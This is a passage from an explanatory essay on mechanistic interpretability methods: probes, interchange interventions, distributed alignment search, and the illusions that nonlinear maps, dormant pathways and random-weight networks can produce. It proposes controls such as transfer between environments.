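The first three were most readable at the position of the digit D in the prompt. But they were also substantially readable there before the networks were trained, in some cases almost as readable as afterwards. This may be partly because the probes' examples covered only ten bases per network, so Bᴰ took only a few dozen values. Because the examples were shuffled before being divided for cross-validation, a probe could memorise most of those values.

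To find out what the network reads from the digit position, Darade and Thorat ran it on one prompt but had the output positions read the digit position of another prompt, the donor. They changed nothing else.

| Donor differs only in | Network gives its own prompt's answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Only the donor's D affected the answer. If the output depended on a quotient stored at the digit position, a donor with a different N would also have changed the answer. In these networks a position can influence only later positions, and in the test prompts only the output positions come after D. The quotients at the digit position are therefore by-products that the network does not use.

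These by-products also recurred in three separately trained networks, which contradicts the earlier suggestion that unused structure differs between networks. Much of what the probes detect probably comes from the architecture and inputs, and training does not push the network to remove it.

The connections that the networks did use also recurred. A search for the connections that matter found 18 across the three networks, 17 of which were common to all three. These connections carry N, B and D to the output positions, mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not break down the computation at the output positions, so they leave open whether the network calculates a quotient there.

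### Maps that do the algorithm's work

A rotation can find only variables that lie in a flat subspace. Geiger and colleagues note that a nonlinear map could replace it, as long as the map is invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm for its task with an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

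- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

After a swap, some coordinates come from the base input and the rest from the source input, so usually no single input would have produced the combination. An unrestricted map can turn that combination back into any activations, including ones that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so a match between the network's answer and the algorithm's is not evidence of how the network normally works.

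Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using small reversible networks as maps. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the algorithm's single variable was the order in which the names appear. The maps reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, a complex map's score was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while a rotation's score roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

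The earlier Bayesian example assumed that an intervention would succeed only 5% of the time if the network doesn't use the variable. But if a flexible map succeeds 80% of the time whether or not the network uses the variable, its success leaves the probability of causal encoding at 0.496.

Testing in a different environment restores much of the test's value. In the main experiment, the fitting and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, even complex maps failed in the untrained network. In the trained network, a nonlinear map still worked perfectly and a rotation worked reasonably well. The map for the untrained network had evidently learned something about particular names. This is one comparison in one size of model, and new names are a mild change, but changing them was enough to distinguish the network that had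 learned the task from the untrained one.

Another of their results suggests memorisation. For the task with two pairs of objects, their maps could not find the variable that represents which object comes first. The IIA on the fitting data stayed below 0.55 with 1.28 million examples but rose above 0.99 with only 1,000.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even when the map is restricted to a rotation, a swap can change the output through a route the network does not normally use.

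Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Only unit 3 carries x to the output, because unit 1 tracks x but has no connection to the output, and unit 2 has a connection but is always zero.

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, so that the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping unit 3 gives an output of 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally and leaves out unit 3 gives the same output. The base and source scores along this direction differ only because of unit 1, but the swap spreads the difference over both units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, even though the swap does not change unit 3, which normally carries the signal.

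Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2, again in the task with John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, once among the feed-forward units of layer 8 and once in the residual stream. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction, which has no effect on the next step, like unit 1 in the toy network. At least 2,304 of the feed-forward layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected.

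| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss of 100% means that, on average, the model is no longer more likely to output one name than the other. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the feed-forward direction's effect but almost none of the residual direction's.

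Wu, Geiger and others who had worked on distributed alignment search disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same check to unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees is a good answer. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output, because the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the right unit fails the check. They conclude that these cases are facts about distributed representations and not illusions. They also consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since their own work on a chat model called Alpaca gave an IIA of around 85% even in new settings.

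The first objection is correct, so a direction should not be dismissed only because it loses effect without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network's distinction between good and bad directions is artificial, because rotating its hidden layer swaps their roles. They anticipated the second objection, arguing that several components share the signal in this task, so three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer.

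The result in the first row of the table is harder to explain away. Swapping every activation in the feed-forward layer also swaps the direction, yet it slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Either the layer doesn't normally carry the signal, or it carries two versions that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider the second explanation possible but implausible, because by their argument such a direction should exist in every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate.

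Testing on new inputs would not reveal a dormant pathway. In the toy network, the misleading swap gives the right output for every pair of inputs, because the weights and the idle unit stay the same. The activations are a better clue, because the swap produced (3, 2, 1), but unit 2 is always zero in an ordinary run.

### Interpretable results from random weights

Some methods give convincing results even when a network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that automatic scores for how interpretable a network's features are can fail to distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical inference, with alternatives to rule out. Its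 title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many it made.

A random layer can look meaningful because it preserves much of its input. If a layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and has at least as many units as inputs, random weights will almost certainly lose no information, so a linear probe on those sums can do exactly as well as one on the inputs. For example, if a linear probe can detect redness from a photograph's pixels, another can detect it from such a layer in an untrained network.

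An artefact of this kind would pass every test of recurrence. A researcher could read redness from ten untrained networks as easily as from one, using photographs from any orchard with red apples. Repetition helps rule out an accident of one dataset, but not an artefact of the method, because the researcher uses the same method in each new environment.

An untrained network is thus an environment in which a learned pattern should not recur. The truth probes of Bao and colleagues passed this test, while the probes for quotients did not. A trained network may still use a pattern that fails the test, since training can build on something that random weights already supply, but being able to read the variable is then no evidence of learning.

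Swaps also need a random-network control, even when they use rotations. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on random networks for the task with two pairs of objects. The search did no better than chance in small networks, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger random network has more random structure to search.

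### Fixing the pattern in one environment and swapping it in another

If a probe still works in a new environment, the pattern it detects may be a by-product with no causal role. Swaps test for a causal role, but when the pattern is fitted and tested in one environment, they can succeed because it is overfitted to that environment. A stricter test combines transfer and intervention by learning the pattern in environment A and using it unchanged for swaps in environment B.

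For ripeness, A could be an orchard where apples redden as they ripen, and B a set of photographs in which colour and ripeness vary independently. If the pattern encodes ripeness, swapping it in B between a ripe and an unripe apple of the same colour should change the decision, while swapping it between a red and a green apple that are equally ripe should not. Swaps in B can therefore help distinguish between the possible explanations for a successful probe or a successful swap in A.

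| Explanation | Probe from A, used in B | Swap from A, used in B | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal encoding of ripeness | Works | Works | |
| By-product | Works | No effect | |
| Encoding of redness | Fails | Decision follows colour | |
| Memorised map | May work | Fails | |
| Dormant pathway | Works | Works | Swap the whole layer, and look for unusual activations |
| Artefact of the method | Works | May work | Repeat the search in untrained networks |

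A random direction is also a weak control, because swapping along it barely changes the activations. By the earlier chance calculation, a random direction in a layer of 768 units typically captures only 3.6% of the distance between two inputs, so almost any learned direction will look better. A matched control should change the activations as much as the learned pattern does, for instance by rescaling the random swap. It should also come from a search, as the learned pattern does. One way to do this is to run the full search for a variable that the network has no reason to store, as Geiger and colleagues did with the first object. This also gives the control the same number of dimensions as the learned pattern.

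The test can extend to further training of the same model. Li and colleagues came close to this when they took the misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and removed it from another, although removing a direction lets us predict less than swapping it does. Nadaf both removed and injected a persona subspace, but used a single starting model.

To swap a pattern between separately trained networks, a researcher first has to translate it. The researcher should derive the translation by matching the two networks' activations on the same inputs, without using the results of the swap. If the researcher adjusts the translation until the second network gives the right answers, the translation itself can perform the algorithm's computation, as the maps did in the untrained Pythia models, and a successful swap would no longer be evidence that the pattern recurred.
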